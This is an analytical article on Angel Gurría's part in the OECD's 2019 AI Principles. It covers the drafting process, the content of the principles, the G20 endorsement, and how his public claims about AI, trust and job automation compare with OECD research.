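# Angel Gurría and the OECD's 2019 AI Principles

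## Gurría, his office and the OECD's early work on AI

Angel Gurría (in full, José Ángel Gurría Treviño) is a Mexican economist and diplomat who was Secretary-General of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) from June 2006 to May 2021. The OECD is a Paris-based body of 38 member countries that compares their policies and sets standards. In May 2019, during Gurría's third term, its then 36 members and six other countries adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles for "trustworthy AI" and five recommendations to governments make up the OECD AI Principles. By "trustworthy AI", the OECD means AI that, among other things, respects rights and is transparent, safe and accountable. A few weeks later the G20, a forum of large economies, based its own AI principles on the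 OECD's.

Before joining the OECD, Gurría worked in the Mexican government, mostly in finance. In the 1980s he led Mexico's negotiations to restructure its foreign debt. Under President Ernesto Zedillo, he was foreign minister from December 1994 to the end of 1997 and finance minister from January 1998 to November 2000. He chaired the OECD's annual meeting of ministers in 1999. Zedillo's successor, Vicente Fox, nominated him for OECD secretary-general in 2005, and he won the post after about 150 interviews in the member countries. In 2015 the members renewed his mandate for 2016 to 2021. Mathias Cormann, a former Australian finance minister, succeeded him.

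Little in Gurría's career concerns computing. His closest connection to the field is a seat, from 2010, on the Broadband Commission for Digital Development, an international body that promotes broadband as a means of development. Any contribution he made to the AI Principles was as head of the OECD rather than as a specialist, so it depended largely on what that office allowed him to do.

### What a Secretary-General may do

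Twenty governments signed the OECD's founding treaty in Paris in December 1960. Under the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), every act of the organisation comes from a Council in which each member has one vote. The Council appoints the Secretary-General for five years, and he answers to it. He appoints the staff, within plans the Council approves, and presents the annual budget. He may submit proposals to the Council or to any other OECD body. He also chairs Council meetings of the permanent representatives, who are the members' ambassadors to the OECD. Neither he nor his staff may take instructions from any government.

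He has no vote and cannot commit a member to anything. All members must agree to a decision or recommendation, so one government can block it. But if a government abstains, the others can still adopt the text, which then applies only to them.

The Secretary-General chairs the OECD Council when ambassadors meet, but not when ministers do. Under the Convention, the Council designates a chairman each year for its ministerial sessions. The Council adopted the AI Recommendation at its 2019 ministerial session, where Gurría neither presided nor voted. *The promises of digital transformation*, a report from the internet-governance news service Digital Watch, records that Peter Pellegrini, prime minister of the Slovak Republic, was the chair that year.

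Most of the work on an OECD standard happens well before it reaches the Council. According to the OECD, members request standards, expert committees negotiate them and governments agree on them by consensus. Each committee covers its own field and consists of officials from the member governments. The secretariat, the permanent staff under the Secretary-General, supports the committees with research and drafting. Once a committee has settled on a text, it proposes it to the Council. In the AI Recommendation, the Council names the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (now the Digital Policy Committee) as the proposer and gives it the follow-up work. It asks the Secretary-General only to help disseminate the text.

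A Secretary-General therefore has influence mainly early in the process, through what he proposes, where he puts staff and money, and what he urges on ministers. This influence leaves fewer written traces than a committee's draft does, so Gurría's share is hard to measure.

### Recommendations and soft law

The OECD has developed around 460 substantive legal instruments since 1961, including Decisions and Recommendations. A Decision is legally binding on every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but it carries a political commitment to its principles and an expectation that its Adherents, the members and non-members that have signed up to it, will do their best to implement them. Lawyers call such non-binding rules "soft law".

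An Adherent faces no legal penalty for ignoring a Recommendation, so it is reasonable to ask what such a text can change. On the day of adoption, the OECD (2019) acknowledged that the AI Principles were not legally binding and pointed to two older texts, on privacy and on corporate governance, that had proved influential despite also lacking legal force. The OECD was advocating for the Principles when it made this comparison, but the comparison can be checked.

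The OECD Council adopted its privacy guidelines, the *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy*, in September 1980. The organisation had first taken up the subject in 1969, held a seminar in 1974 and a symposium in 1977, and then convened an expert group under the Australian jurist Michael Kirby. The Guidelines' eight short principles cover limits on collecting personal data, data quality, permitted purposes and uses, security, openness, a person's right to see and challenge data about themselves, and accountability. The OECD's work on AI later followed a similar route, through conferences, an expert group, a committee and the Council, but took about three years instead of eleven.

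Australia shows how such a text can end up in a statute. The Australian Law Reform Commission traced the connection in *Development of current Australian privacy principles*. The preamble to the country's Privacy Act records that the OECD Council had recommended the Guidelines and that Australia intended to take part. The Act's eleven principles for government agencies, in place since 1988, and its ten for private organisations, which Parliament added in 2000, are both based on the Guidelines. Most of the OECD's eight principles appear there explicitly. Accountability has no principle of its own, but provisions on investigating complaints cover parts of it. Australia was not obliged to legislate, but once it did, compliance became a legal duty.

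The Australian preamble is better evidence than the wider figures because the legislators themselves named the source. In 2021 the OECD reported to its Council that every Adherent answering its questionnaire had privacy legislation and an enforcement authority. But the survey was the OECD's own and covered only the governments that replied, and a country may pass a privacy law for reasons unconnected with the OECD. Members of the European Union, for instance, have EU law to follow.

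General principles also become outdated. The Commission quoted a critic, John Gaudin, who thought the Guidelines were too rooted in the technology and culture of the 1970s to adapt. Kirby wrote in 1999 that they were becoming outdated. He called the openness principle one of the weakest and said it needed new attention because of the internet. When the OECD revised the Guidelines in 2013, it left the eight core principles unchanged and worked on how to apply them.

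Corporate governance, the rules by which shareholders, boards and managers run a company, followed a somewhat different course. Ministers called for standards in April 1998, according to the OECD, and the Council adopted a set of principles in 1999, the year Gurría chaired the ministerial meeting as Mexico's finance minister. The principles became a formal Recommendation only with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), which the Council revised again in 2023. By 2020, according to a report to the Council, most Adherents had amended their company law, securities law or both to bring them closer to the Principles.

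Pressure to follow the OECD's corporate governance Principles came partly from outside the organisation. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, counts them among its key standards. The World Bank benchmarks its member countries against them, as the Financial Stability Board's *G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023) explains, and the International Monetary Fund also draws on them when it assesses countries' financial sectors. These assessments give finance ministries a practical reason to take a non-binding text seriously. The OECD could encourage other institutions to support its standards in this way but could not require it. In the AI Recommendation, the Council provided only for the usual internal follow-up, in which the digital policy committee reports back on implementation.

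The two precedents show that an OECD text can shape national law without being binding. But the OECD picked these two successes from several hundred instruments, so they don't show how often a Recommendation has that effect.

### AI at the OECD in 2016 and 2017

Governments were already discussing AI when the OECD took it up. Japan held the 2016 presidency of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, and the group's information and communications ministers met in Takamatsu that April. Japan's minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed there that they begin discussing common principles for AI research and development.

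The OECD dates its policy work on AI to the same year, starting with a Technology Foresight Forum on the subject. A conference, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", followed in 2017. Meanwhile, the organisation studied the state of the technology, its economic and social effects, and what governments and others were doing about it. In its background note to the Recommendation, the OECD says this work demonstrated the need for a stable international policy environment. The note was written after the Council had adopted the text, and it may make the progress from forum to standard look more direct than it seemed to the people involved.

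The other strand began in 2016, when ministers responsible for the digital economy met in Cancún. The OECD later said that meeting had paved the way for its work on AI and for Going Digital, a large project on how digital technology was changing economies and how governments should respond.

Accounts of when Going Digital began differ slightly. Gurría (2019), in *Remarks by Angel Gurría*, told a Paris audience that ministers had launched it at Cancún and that work started in 2017. An OECD leaflet says it was officially launched in Berlin on 12 January 2017, alongside the opening event of the digital programme for Germany's G20 presidency. The two accounts are consistent if ministers gave Going Digital its political mandate at Cancún and the public launch followed in Berlin.

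Going Digital was what the OECD calls a horizontal project, meaning that it cut across the organisation's usual departments. According to the OECD's *Going Digital* (2017), ten directorates of the secretariat and more than 14 committees took part, and the digital policy committee led and coordinated the work. Digital Watch's *OECD Project going digital* (2017) covers a session at which Molly Lesher, the project's coordinator, said it aimed to understand how the digital transformation affects the economy and society, give policymakers tools for regulating in that changing environment, and narrow the gap between technology and policy.

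The main results, released at a summit in Paris on 11 March 2019, were a policy report, *Going Digital: Shaping Policies, Improving Lives*, a roadmap for better measurement, and an online toolkit with which countries could assess their own digital development. They drew on over 100 other reports. The policy framework had seven parts: access, use, innovation, jobs, social prosperity, trust and market openness. The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), which represents organised labour at the OECD, criticised the implementation strategy in its *Outcomes of the OECD's Going Digital first phase*. It considered the strategy top-down, focused on senior executives and the centre of government, with little said about stakeholders. It wanted the next phase to give more weight to democratic governance and precautionary regulation.

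AI is not one of the seven parts, and it would be a mistake to treat the AI Principles as a product of Going Digital. The OECD's history of the Recommendation mentions the forum and the conference but not the project. But the same committee led both the project and the work on the Principles, and the OECD listed the members of its AI expert group on the Going Digital pages of its website.

### How far Gurría drove it

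There is good evidence that Gurría backed the digital work from early on. On the day of the Berlin launch, Germany's economics ministry, BMWi (2017), published an article he wrote with the minister, Sigmar Gabriel. They mentioned AI only once, listing it with cloud computing and big data as future drivers of "innovation, participation and social welfare". Their three priorities were fast internet connections, the digitalisation of manufacturing, and the free flow of information with privacy and security. They also promised that the OECD and the German presidency would deliver concrete policy recommendations.

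Gurría set out his aims in papers he sent to ministers each year. In the OECD's *2017 Strategic Orientations of the Secretary-General* (2017), he described work across departments as a goal of his eleven years in office, and Going Digital was organised that way. He also asked for a "full-fledged OECD digital strategy" that countries could adapt, and said it would draw on Going Digital. The project had been running for about four months by then, so the paper shows him building on it but doesn't show that it was his idea.

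The OECD's *Secretary-General's Report to Ministers 2017* records that ministers welcomed Gurría's role in proposing new initiatives, but the compliment is general and the report was his own. In March 2019, he credited the ministers at Cancún with launching Going Digital. His account is fairly good evidence on that point, since he had no evident reason to play down his part.

The OECD's *2018 Strategic Orientations of the Secretary-General* (2018) contains the passage that bears most closely on the AI Principles. In it, Gurría listed preparing for the digital transformation among five priorities for the organisation and argued for faster standard-setting in critical areas where technology was changing quickly. The document was published under his own responsibility and did not necessarily reflect the members' official views, so it is useful evidence of his thinking. However, he added that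 the five priorities reflected what members had recently told him they wanted.

The paper was for a meeting of ministers on 30 and 31 May 2018. That month the digital policy committee agreed to form the expert group that would scope the AI Principles. The OECD's account of the drafting traces the group to the committee without mentioning Gurría, and the passage on standards names no particular technology. The committee may still have been responding to a push from the top, though it hardly needed his prompting, since the OECD had already been working on AI for two years.

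## What the official documents show: drafting, text and G20 endorsement

The OECD's digital policy committee decided to set up an expert group in May 2018, and the principles were adopted a year later. The public papers from that period include a list of the experts, notes by people who attended the meetings, and the agreed texts. They show when most of the steps happened and who took part, but contain much less about who argued for what.

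### From expert group to adoption

The committee wanted the group to scope principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI", so wider use of AI was a goal from the start. According to TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, governments and the OECD's advisory committees nominated most of the members, and a smaller number were invited.

The OECD lists 55 members of the expert group that scoped the Principles. Thirty-one represented countries, including three outside the OECD: Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Nobody on the list represented China. The European Commission sent two officials, and nine members spoke for business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community. The 13 invited experts included Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind. Wonki Min, a vice-minister at South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, chaired both the group and the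 digital policy committee, whose officials negotiated the Principles.

The group met four times: in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai on 8 and 9 February. Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner of Mexico's telecommunications regulator, told his colleagues at home about the Dubai meeting in *Informe que presenta el Comisionado Javier Juárez Mojica* (2019). He reported that the experts reviewed the whole text and its structure and approved it in general. A subgroup he moderated with the Slovenian researcher Marko Grobelnik also finished its proposal for a definition of AI. It had sought wording that was technically sound, clear to non-specialists and flexible enough to remain valid as the technology changed.

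The committee wrote the draft Recommendation itself, drawing on the expert group's final paper and consulting other OECD bodies. The OECD says the group's work "informed" the draft, which is more accurate than the common statement that 50 experts wrote the Principles.

The committee approved the final draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, leaving only the formal adoption. Pam Dixon, who runs the World Privacy Forum, a research and advocacy group, was a member of the expert group and attended the committee as a delegate. In *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final*, Dixon (2019) says the committee made the decision at about 4 p.m. on the Friday.

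The OECD's 36 members adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019 at the annual ministerial meeting in Paris, together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The OECD's *2019 Ministerial Council Statement* (2019) records the decision in a single line, next to revised codes on liberalisation and guidelines against corruption in state-owned companies.

### The American and Korean roles

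American support drew particular attention because the Trump administration was pulling away from other international agreements. Michael Kratsios, the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, announced it in a speech in Paris the day before the OECD adopted the principles. The White House later highlighted his statement that "America and likeminded democracies of the world will commit to common AI principles".

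Kratsios also said that the United States had helped draft the text, and the expert group's membership list supports this. It includes three American officials, one of whom, Jim Kurose of the National Science Foundation, co-moderated the subgroup on the life cycle of AI systems.

The speech is a less reliable guide to what the Recommendation contains. In the copy on LittleSis, an online database of influential people, Kratsios said the Recommendation called for "flexible, light touch policy environments". The Recommendation does not use the phrase "light touch". Under its nearest clause, governments should review and adapt their rules to encourage innovation and competition, which they could do with strict rules or loose ones. Kratsios also warned against a rush to impose "onerous and duplicative regulations", so the administration was presenting the text to its own side as a case for regulatory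 restraint.

Fiona Alexander, a Commerce Department official who had been in the expert group, gave the official explanation for why the United States signed. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (2019), she argued that the agreement fitted the president's February 2019 executive order on AI, and that the OECD was a place where the United States could promote a "pro-innovation agenda" among countries with democratic values. An unnamed OECD official, quoted in the National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019), gave a more tactical reason, saying that Washington wanted to keep some control over international agreements on technology and worried that Europe was becoming the world's rule-setter after its data protection regulation. The two explanations are compatible, but the second rests on one anonymous source.

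Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital economy policy division, told the same outlet that the Americans had made compromises throughout the negotiation. The outlet didn't specify what they gave up, and the adopted text has no record of earlier wording.

Korea's formal roles are documented, but none of the public papers ties a particular clause to it. Besides Min's two chairs, Korea had two other members in the expert group and was a vice-chair of the ministerial meeting, along with Canada. At an OECD (2021) event that Korea sponsored, its vice-minister, named in the summary only as Cho, cited the two chairs as evidence of the country's important role. Dixon, who had less reason to praise Korea, credited Min and two OECD officials with "extraordinary leadership and skill". A chair can settle disputes and keep a negotiation on schedule, and this negotiation took ten months.

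### What the 2019 text contains

The OECD's 2019 text defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, and so influence a real or virtual environment, with a degree of autonomy that may vary. The definition names no technique, so it could cover a program that follows hand-written rules as well as one that has learned from data. It suited the systems governments were worried about in 2019, which sorted, scored and predicted. Programs that write text or make images fitted it less well, and the Council added "content" to the list of outputs in 2023.

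Two further definitions determine who should do what. "AI actors" are the people and organisations with an active part in a system's life cycle, from design to operation. "Stakeholders" are everyone involved in or affected by the system, including people who have no control over it.

Section 1 of the Recommendation contains the five principles:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Stakeholders should pursue good outcomes for people and the planet, such as greater human capabilities, less inequality and a protected natural environment.
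2. Human-centred values and fairness. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights, and should have safeguards such as "capacity for human determination".
3. Transparency and explainability. AI actors should make people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, and should enable those it affects to understand the outcome and, if it harms them, to challenge it.
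4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk, even under foreseeable misuse. AI actors should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risks continuously.
5. Accountability. AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles, according to their roles.

The principles use "should" throughout, and all but the first include the qualification "consistent with the state of art", usually with a reference to context. This wording helps the text remain applicable as technology changes. It also leaves companies a good deal of room to decide how much explanation or human review is enough.

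Under Section 2, governments should consider long-term public investment in AI research and in open, representative datasets, and encourage private investment in both. They should foster the infrastructure that AI needs and ways of sharing data safely, such as data trusts, in which a steward manages data on behalf of others. They should also review their regulations and provide controlled settings for testing AI systems. They should support training and a fair transition for workers as jobs change, and cooperate across borders on technical standards and comparable measurements of AI.

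The five recommendations do not include passing an AI law or creating a regulator. Adherents also choose how to implement the principles in Section 1.

In its note on the September 2018 meeting, the trade union body TUAC asked for human command over AI, a right of explanation, funding for workers whose jobs change, and a place for collective bargaining. The adopted text has milder provisions on most of these: human determination where appropriate, information for people affected, and support for displaced workers. It mentions "social dialogue", the usual term for talks between unions, employers and governments, but not collective bargaining. Other participants may have wanted the same things, so the overlap doesn't prove that the unions' requests led to these provisions.

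### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses software to assess loan applications, and the software turns one down. The software makes a recommendation or decision for an objective the bank has set, such as limiting defaults, so it is an AI system under the 2019 definition. The bank is an AI actor because it operates the software, and if another company built the software, that company is an AI actor too. The applicant is a stakeholder.

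Under the fairness principle, the bank should make sure the software does not discriminate, for instance by using postcodes as a proxy for ethnic origin. It should also respect the applicant's privacy in the data it uses. "Capacity for human determination" would most naturally mean that an employee can review and overturn the refusal, though the bank could argue that a small loan does not warrant this.

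The transparency principle is the most useful to the applicant. The bank should disclose that an AI system was involved and enable the applicant to understand the result. It should also give "plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors, and the logic" behind the refusal, so that the applicant can contest it. A bare statement that the score was too low would not be enough. If the bank explained that the software had counted a debt the applicant had already repaid, the applicant would have something specific to correct. A bank with a very complex model might reply that no better explanation is technically possible, and the reference to the state of the art gives it some cover. (Since 2024 the clause on explaining factors and logic has applied only "where feasible and useful".)

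To answer such a challenge, the bank needs records. Under the robustness principle, it should be able to trace the data and steps that led to the refusal, and keep checking the system for bias after deployment. Under the accountability principle, it cannot simply blame the software, though the text does not specify how to divide responsibility between the bank and its supplier.

If the bank ignores all this, the applicant has no remedy under the Recommendation, which creates no right to sue, no complaints body and no penalty. The digital policy committee's follow-up does not cover individual cases. The applicant would have to turn to national law on consumer credit, discrimination or data protection, and how much that helps depends on the country. Citing the Principles to a regulator or legislator in an adhering country might still help, because that country's government has accepted them.

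Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, also used lending as an example at the OECD's 2021 event to show how bias in a system could deny people a fair chance. He wanted governments to build on the OECD's work by putting rules into their regulatory systems, so that someone in the applicant's position could rely on those rules as well as on argument.

### From Paris to Tsukuba and Osaka

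Under Japan's 2019 presidency, G20 trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its Recommendation. In the G20 (2019) ministerial statement, they committed themselves to a "human-centered approach to AI", guided by non-binding G20 AI Principles "drawn from the OECD Recommendation". The principles are in an annex.

The G20 annex has the same five principles and five recommendations as the OECD text, in the same order and nearly the same words, with American spelling. It keeps the clause about governments working together "in the OECD", although several G20 countries are not members. The G20 left out the preamble, the definitions and the instructions for monitoring. Its members therefore agreed on how "AI actors" should treat "AI systems" without agreeing on what either term covers, and they gave nobody the task of reporting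 on what they did.

The G20 "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations, a diplomatic phrase that implies neither approval nor disapproval. The recommendations are the part written for governments, so the ministers were firmer about how developers and users of AI should behave than about what their own governments should do.

The G20's main contribution was to add the support of countries that had not adopted the OECD text. Thirteen of its 19 member countries at the time had already done so, leaving six: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The expert group's list of members included two people from Russia and none from China. The G20 version still kept the sentence on respecting "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values" intact. Kratsios had presented the Principles as a commitment among democracies, but within weeks the governments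 of China and Saudi Arabia had endorsed the same sentence.

The value of this support is open to doubt. The National Observer, reporting on the adoption in Paris, pointed to China's use of AI to increase surveillance of its population. Because the principles had no definitions, monitoring or legal force, a government could support them without changing such a practice. The agreement did bring a modest gain, since other countries could now quote its accepted wording back at China.

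The leaders met in Osaka on 28 and 29 June. In the G20 (2019) leaders' declaration, they "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles", which expresses approval without adopting or endorsing them. The choice of verb was probably deliberate, because elsewhere in the declaration they "endorse" principles on infrastructure investment and whistleblower protection.

Later accounts often use stronger words than "welcomed". The White House wrote that the G20 had "adopted" the principles, and an assessment by the ITUC, the international trade union confederation, says the G20 "endorsed" them. *G20 Osaka Summit (Summary of Outcome)* (2019), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the principles among the summit's supplementary documents, which may have encouraged the stronger wording. The OECD's background note to the Recommendation uses "welcomed".

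### Gurría in the official papers

Gurría is nearly absent from these documents. The Recommendation, which the committee proposed, mentions the Secretary-General only in the invitation to disseminate it. Gurría was not a member of the expert group. Dixon thanks Min, Carblanc and Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, for their leadership. Wyckoff and Carblanc worked under Gurría, so he can claim some credit for their work, but only for running the organisation. Dixon also thanks "the OECD Secretary" for the invitation to join the expert group, which could mean Gurría or the secretariat.

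Gurría was in Dubai the same week as the experts' last meeting. Juárez Mojica mentions him there only as a speaker at the World Government Summit, which began two days after the experts finished, and recalls a point he made about legal certainty for investors. In Paris on 22 May, Gurría presented the Principles alongside the Slovak prime minister and spoke at the opening. The OECD was one of nine international organisations at the Osaka summit.

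Gurría may have done more in private, for example by calling ministers or pressing Washington and Tokyo to support the text. Membership lists, legal texts and communiqués would not normally record such conversations. They also omit most of the bargaining between governments, including the American compromises that Carblanc mentioned, so Gurría's absence from them is weak evidence that he took no part in the bargaining.

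## What Gurría said about AI, 2019 to 2026

Gurría is much more visible in his speeches than in the negotiating papers. Between February and September 2019 he spoke about AI in Dubai, Barcelona, Paris, Osaka and London, and in July 2020 he was still promoting the Principles to G20 ministers. Most of these speeches were prepared texts he delivered as head of the OECD. They are good evidence of the positions he was willing to take in public, but weaker evidence of what he personally believed, since staff usually help write such speeches and the OECD's members must be able to accept them.

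The repetitions in Gurría's speeches suggest a shared stock of material. In Barcelona on 25 February, Gurría (2019) told the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair, that AI helps people make better decisions, whether they are a shop-floor manager or a doctor in the operating room, and that a smartphone can detect a driver's fatigue. He used all three examples again in his speech on 22 May, the day the Council adopted the Principles, as an OECD (2019) extract shows. By September he had added a farmer to the examples. Several speeches making the same point therefore don't count as separate pieces of evidence. His answers to questions and unscripted asides are fewer, but probably closer to his own views.

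### The argument about trust

On most of these occasions, Gurría made much the same argument. He said that AI could bring large gains, but that people fear bias, intrusion and unsafe systems, and those fears erode trust. Without trust, he argued, the gains would not arrive, so governments must agree on rules. He made this case most concisely in *Setting course for a human-centred AI*, an article for the OECD's magazine that he adapted from his London lecture.

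In Barcelona, he supported his claims about AI's gains with examples and investment figures. He said equity investment in AI start-ups had grown twentyfold since 2011, to $16 billion in 2017. That growth shows investors' expectations of AI rather than its results. He was more careful in the article, where he said that advances were not automatic and that only 11% of small firms analysed big data.

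The OECD has since produced its own estimates, which Karamanli (2026) reviewed in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* for a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. The main estimate is that AI could add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States, and the figure is 1.2 in a newer, more optimistic scenario. Productivity in OECD countries grew by only about 0.5% a year between 2019 and 2023, so even the low end would be a substantial gain. Gurría's first step therefore holds up reasonably well, at least as a forecast.

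When Gurría discussed fears about AI, he tended to conflate actual harms with people's feelings about them. In Barcelona he warned of a "very real danger" of "automatised discrimination" in hiring, lending and criminal justice if existing biases about gender and race passed into software. In his foreword to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019), he added concerns about inequality, climate change, market concentration and the digital divide. But he also spoke repeatedly of "anxieties" that AI was fuelling. A biased lending system needs fixing even if nobody is anxious about it, while an unfounded fear calls for a better explanation. His statement on 22 May connected the two more convincingly, because it based people's trust on how AI systems were designed. The OECD quoted him as saying that governments had to ensure the systems were designed to respect "our values and laws",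 so that people could trust them.

The claim that the gains depend on trust is the weakest part of the case. People often use systems they distrust, particularly when someone else chose them. Karamanli describes an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that takes over parts of a manager's job, such as giving instructions or monitoring staff. In the United States, 90% of the managers said their firm had at least one such tool, as did 79% in the European countries surveyed. Yet two in three managers had at least one concern about whether the tools were trustworthy. Some couldn't follow the software's logic, and some didn't know who would answer for a wrong decision. Trust was evidently not a precondition for adoption in these firms, though they might have bought more of this software if managers had trusted it. Distrust probably matters more for a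 consumer app that people can delete.

Gurría saw risks in both too much and too little regulation. At the Going Digital Summit in Paris on 11 March, Gurría (2019) said that a ban on ride-sharing might make it harder for poor people to get to work, and that tight limits on data might cut off research on dementia. He also said that "too light a touch" might concentrate power and even undermine democratic institutions. Two months later Kratsios, the White House official, presented the Recommendation as a call for "light touch" policy, so the two men recommended the same text with rather different emphases.

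Gurría wanted the rules to be international because he thought no single country had all the answers. At the Osaka summit in June, he told G20 leaders that the digital revolution required common policies, according to the OECD (2019). He also said they were affirming that "the AI we want is centred on people". He sometimes overstated the status of what governments had agreed. In Barcelona he said the OECD was "defining the rules of the game", though the rules would not be binding. In his magazine article, he described the G20 leaders' "welcome" as an endorsement and dated it to July instead of June.

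Gurría mostly valued trust as a means of getting AI adopted. In London he called it the "critical ingredient" for realising AI's potential, and in the foreword he wanted policies that foster "trust in and adoption of AI", the same pairing as in the expert group's mandate. He used the same reasoning at the meeting of G20 digital economy ministers that Saudi Arabia hosted on 22 July 2020 (G20, 2020). Rotenberg's *OECD's Gurria Underscores AI Fairness at G-20 Meeting* quotes him as saying that AI's full potential was still to come, and that achieving it required AI that respected human rights and democratic values. Saudi Arabia had accepted that wording a year earlier, which made it easier for him to repeat it there.

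But he also treated fairness as an end in itself. In Barcelona he warned that "we must avoid" automated discrimination, and gave no commercial reason. In London he called ethics the starting point and said that the pursuit of profit and progress should stop where it affected other people's lives. This is too sweeping as a rule, since almost any business affects other people's lives, but he plainly meant to set a limit on that pursuit.

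The distinction between trust and fairness matters when a harm goes unnoticed. Suppose a hiring system marks down women and neither the employer nor the applicants find out. Fairness is still a reason to correct the system, but trust is not, because everyone already trusts it and adoption proceeds. Gurría never had to choose between the two arguments, because in his speeches they always led to the same policy.

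### "Half the labour force"

Gurría's most striking claims were about work, and their wording varied. The World Government Summit's *133 million new jobs may emerge in shake-up between humans and machines* (2019), a press release about his February appearance in Dubai, quotes him as saying that up to half of all people in OECD countries would be "displaced or affected by technology". In the Dukakis Institute's *How can we ensure that AI benefits society as a whole?*, his remark to the moderator, CNN's Becky Anderson, concerns "half of the workforce that will be displaced". The summit's version of what seems to be the same remark has "affected" at that point. Both are second-hand, and the OECD's research supports only the milder one. (The release also attributes to the OECD a forecast of 133 million new jobs and 75 million displaced ones by 2022. Those numbers match a 2018 forecast by the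 World Economic Forum, and the release does not quote Gurría giving them.)

His prepared text for Barcelona two weeks later is more precise. He put 14% of OECD countries' jobs at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years, said that another 32% could change significantly, then added, "This is half the labour force!" The two shares add up to 46%, which is roughly half, but the total seems to suggest that all of those jobs are at high risk, when only the 14% are.

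The percentages come from *Automation, skills use and training*, a 2018 OECD working paper by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini. It builds on a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who used experts' judgements of which occupations machines could take over to estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, but people with the same job title often do different things. To rate individual jobs, Nedelkoska and Quintini used the Survey of Adult Skills, in which the OECD asks workers about the tasks they perform.

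Quintini (2019) outlined the procedure in *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, a set of conference slides. The researchers began with the Canadian respondents, whose occupations were recorded in enough detail to match the ones the experts had rated. They then looked at how the ratings related to "bottlenecks", or tasks that are hard to automate: working with the hands or in cramped spaces, thinking originally, and persuading or caring for people. Finally, they used that relationship to estimate the probability of automation for each worker's job in all 32 countries in the survey. A clerk who spends the day negotiating with suppliers would have a lower probability than one who only enters their invoices.

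The change of method greatly lowered the estimate. Hyee's later OECD account of the research puts 10% of US jobs at high risk of automation, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47%.

"High risk" in the 2018 study means a probability of automation above 70%. The 14% of jobs in this group amounted to more than 66 million workers, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). Another 32% of jobs had a probability between 50% and 70%. The OECD expected these jobs to change substantially but survive, so they should not be counted as job losses. The remaining 54% were at lower risk. The OECD's *Policy Brief on the Future of Work* (2018) concluded that only one in seven jobs might be lost, while many others would change.

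Even the 14% is an estimate of what machines could do, based on expert opinion from 2013, rather than a forecast of unemployment. Whether employers replace people also depends on how quickly firms adopt the technology, and new jobs may appear meanwhile. Quintini wrote in a slide heading that fears of mass technological unemployment were "likely exaggerated". The line between the two groups is also less sharp than the labels suggest, since a job at 69% hardly differs from one at 71%, and some jobs in the lower group could disappear too.

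In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (2021), Georgieff and Milanez later tracked employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment rose in every country. It grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones, so the ratings correctly identified the kinds of work that would grow more slowly. The period ended before programs that write text and code came into wide use, so the results are a poor guide to their effects.

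Gurría chose his words best in a London lecture, which the Wheeler Institute's *AI for Sustainable Development* (2019) dates to 9 September. London Business School published an account of the lecture. He first separated the jobs that might vanish from those facing disruption, then said that practically half the workforce would "suffer some kind of consequence". That wording is still gloomy for changes that could include better pay or less tedious work, both of which he mentioned in the lecture.

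In London, Gurría's main concern was that the people who most needed retraining were the least likely to get it, which would increase inequality. He said low-skilled workers in OECD countries were 40% less likely than high-skilled workers to take part in adult learning. Quintini's slides likewise show that workers in fully automatable jobs received about a quarter as much job-related training as others. But Quintini also describes retraining for new jobs as challenging, especially for the low-skilled, so more places on courses might not be enough.

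He feared the political consequences as well. The richest tenth of people in OECD countries had ten times the income of the poorest tenth, up from seven times a generation earlier, and he compared this gap to a rubber band that eventually snaps. He was still enthusiastic about the technology, and told the audience that the poorer a country was, the more "we should insist on using it".

### Why the later figure is 27%

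Karamanli reported in September 2026 that, on average, 27% of workers in OECD countries are in the occupations most likely to be automated. The OECD had published that figure in *Job markets remain tight though inflation is hitting real wages* (2023). It had changed what it was measuring since Gurría's 14%, so the two figures don't show that the danger almost doubled.

The newer method starts from skills. For the OECD working paper *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, researchers asked AI experts how far machines could perform each of about 100 skills and abilities, then used an American database of job requirements to see which occupations depend on them. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, an occupation counted as highest-risk if it used more than 25 skills and abilities that the experts considered easy to automate. Everyone in such an occupation counts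 toward the total, whatever their own job involves, whereas the 2018 study gave each worker's job its own probability of automation. The OECD's *Employment Outlook* specifies that the 27% covers all automation technologies, including AI.

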